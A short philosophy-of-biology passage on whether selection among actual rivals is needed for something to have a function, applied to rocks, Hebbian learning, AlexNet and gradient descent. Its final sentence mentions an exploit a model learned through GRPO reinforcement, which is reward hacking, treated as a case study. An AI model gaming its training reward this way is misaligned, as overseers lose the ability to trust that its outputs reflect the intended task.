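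Garson requires rivals partly to exclude eroding rocks, but the feedback view excludes them because rocks do not learn. It can also exclude Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection whether or not the result is good. The best remaining reason to require rivals is that selection explains why one thing is there instead of another that was actually available. Anyone who wants a function to explain this should deny that AlexNet's stamp detector has one. Gradient descent is enough if a thing's effects only need to explain why it persists. The choice does not matter for an exploit learned through GRPO, because the answers that contained it had to do better than other answers the model actually gave.
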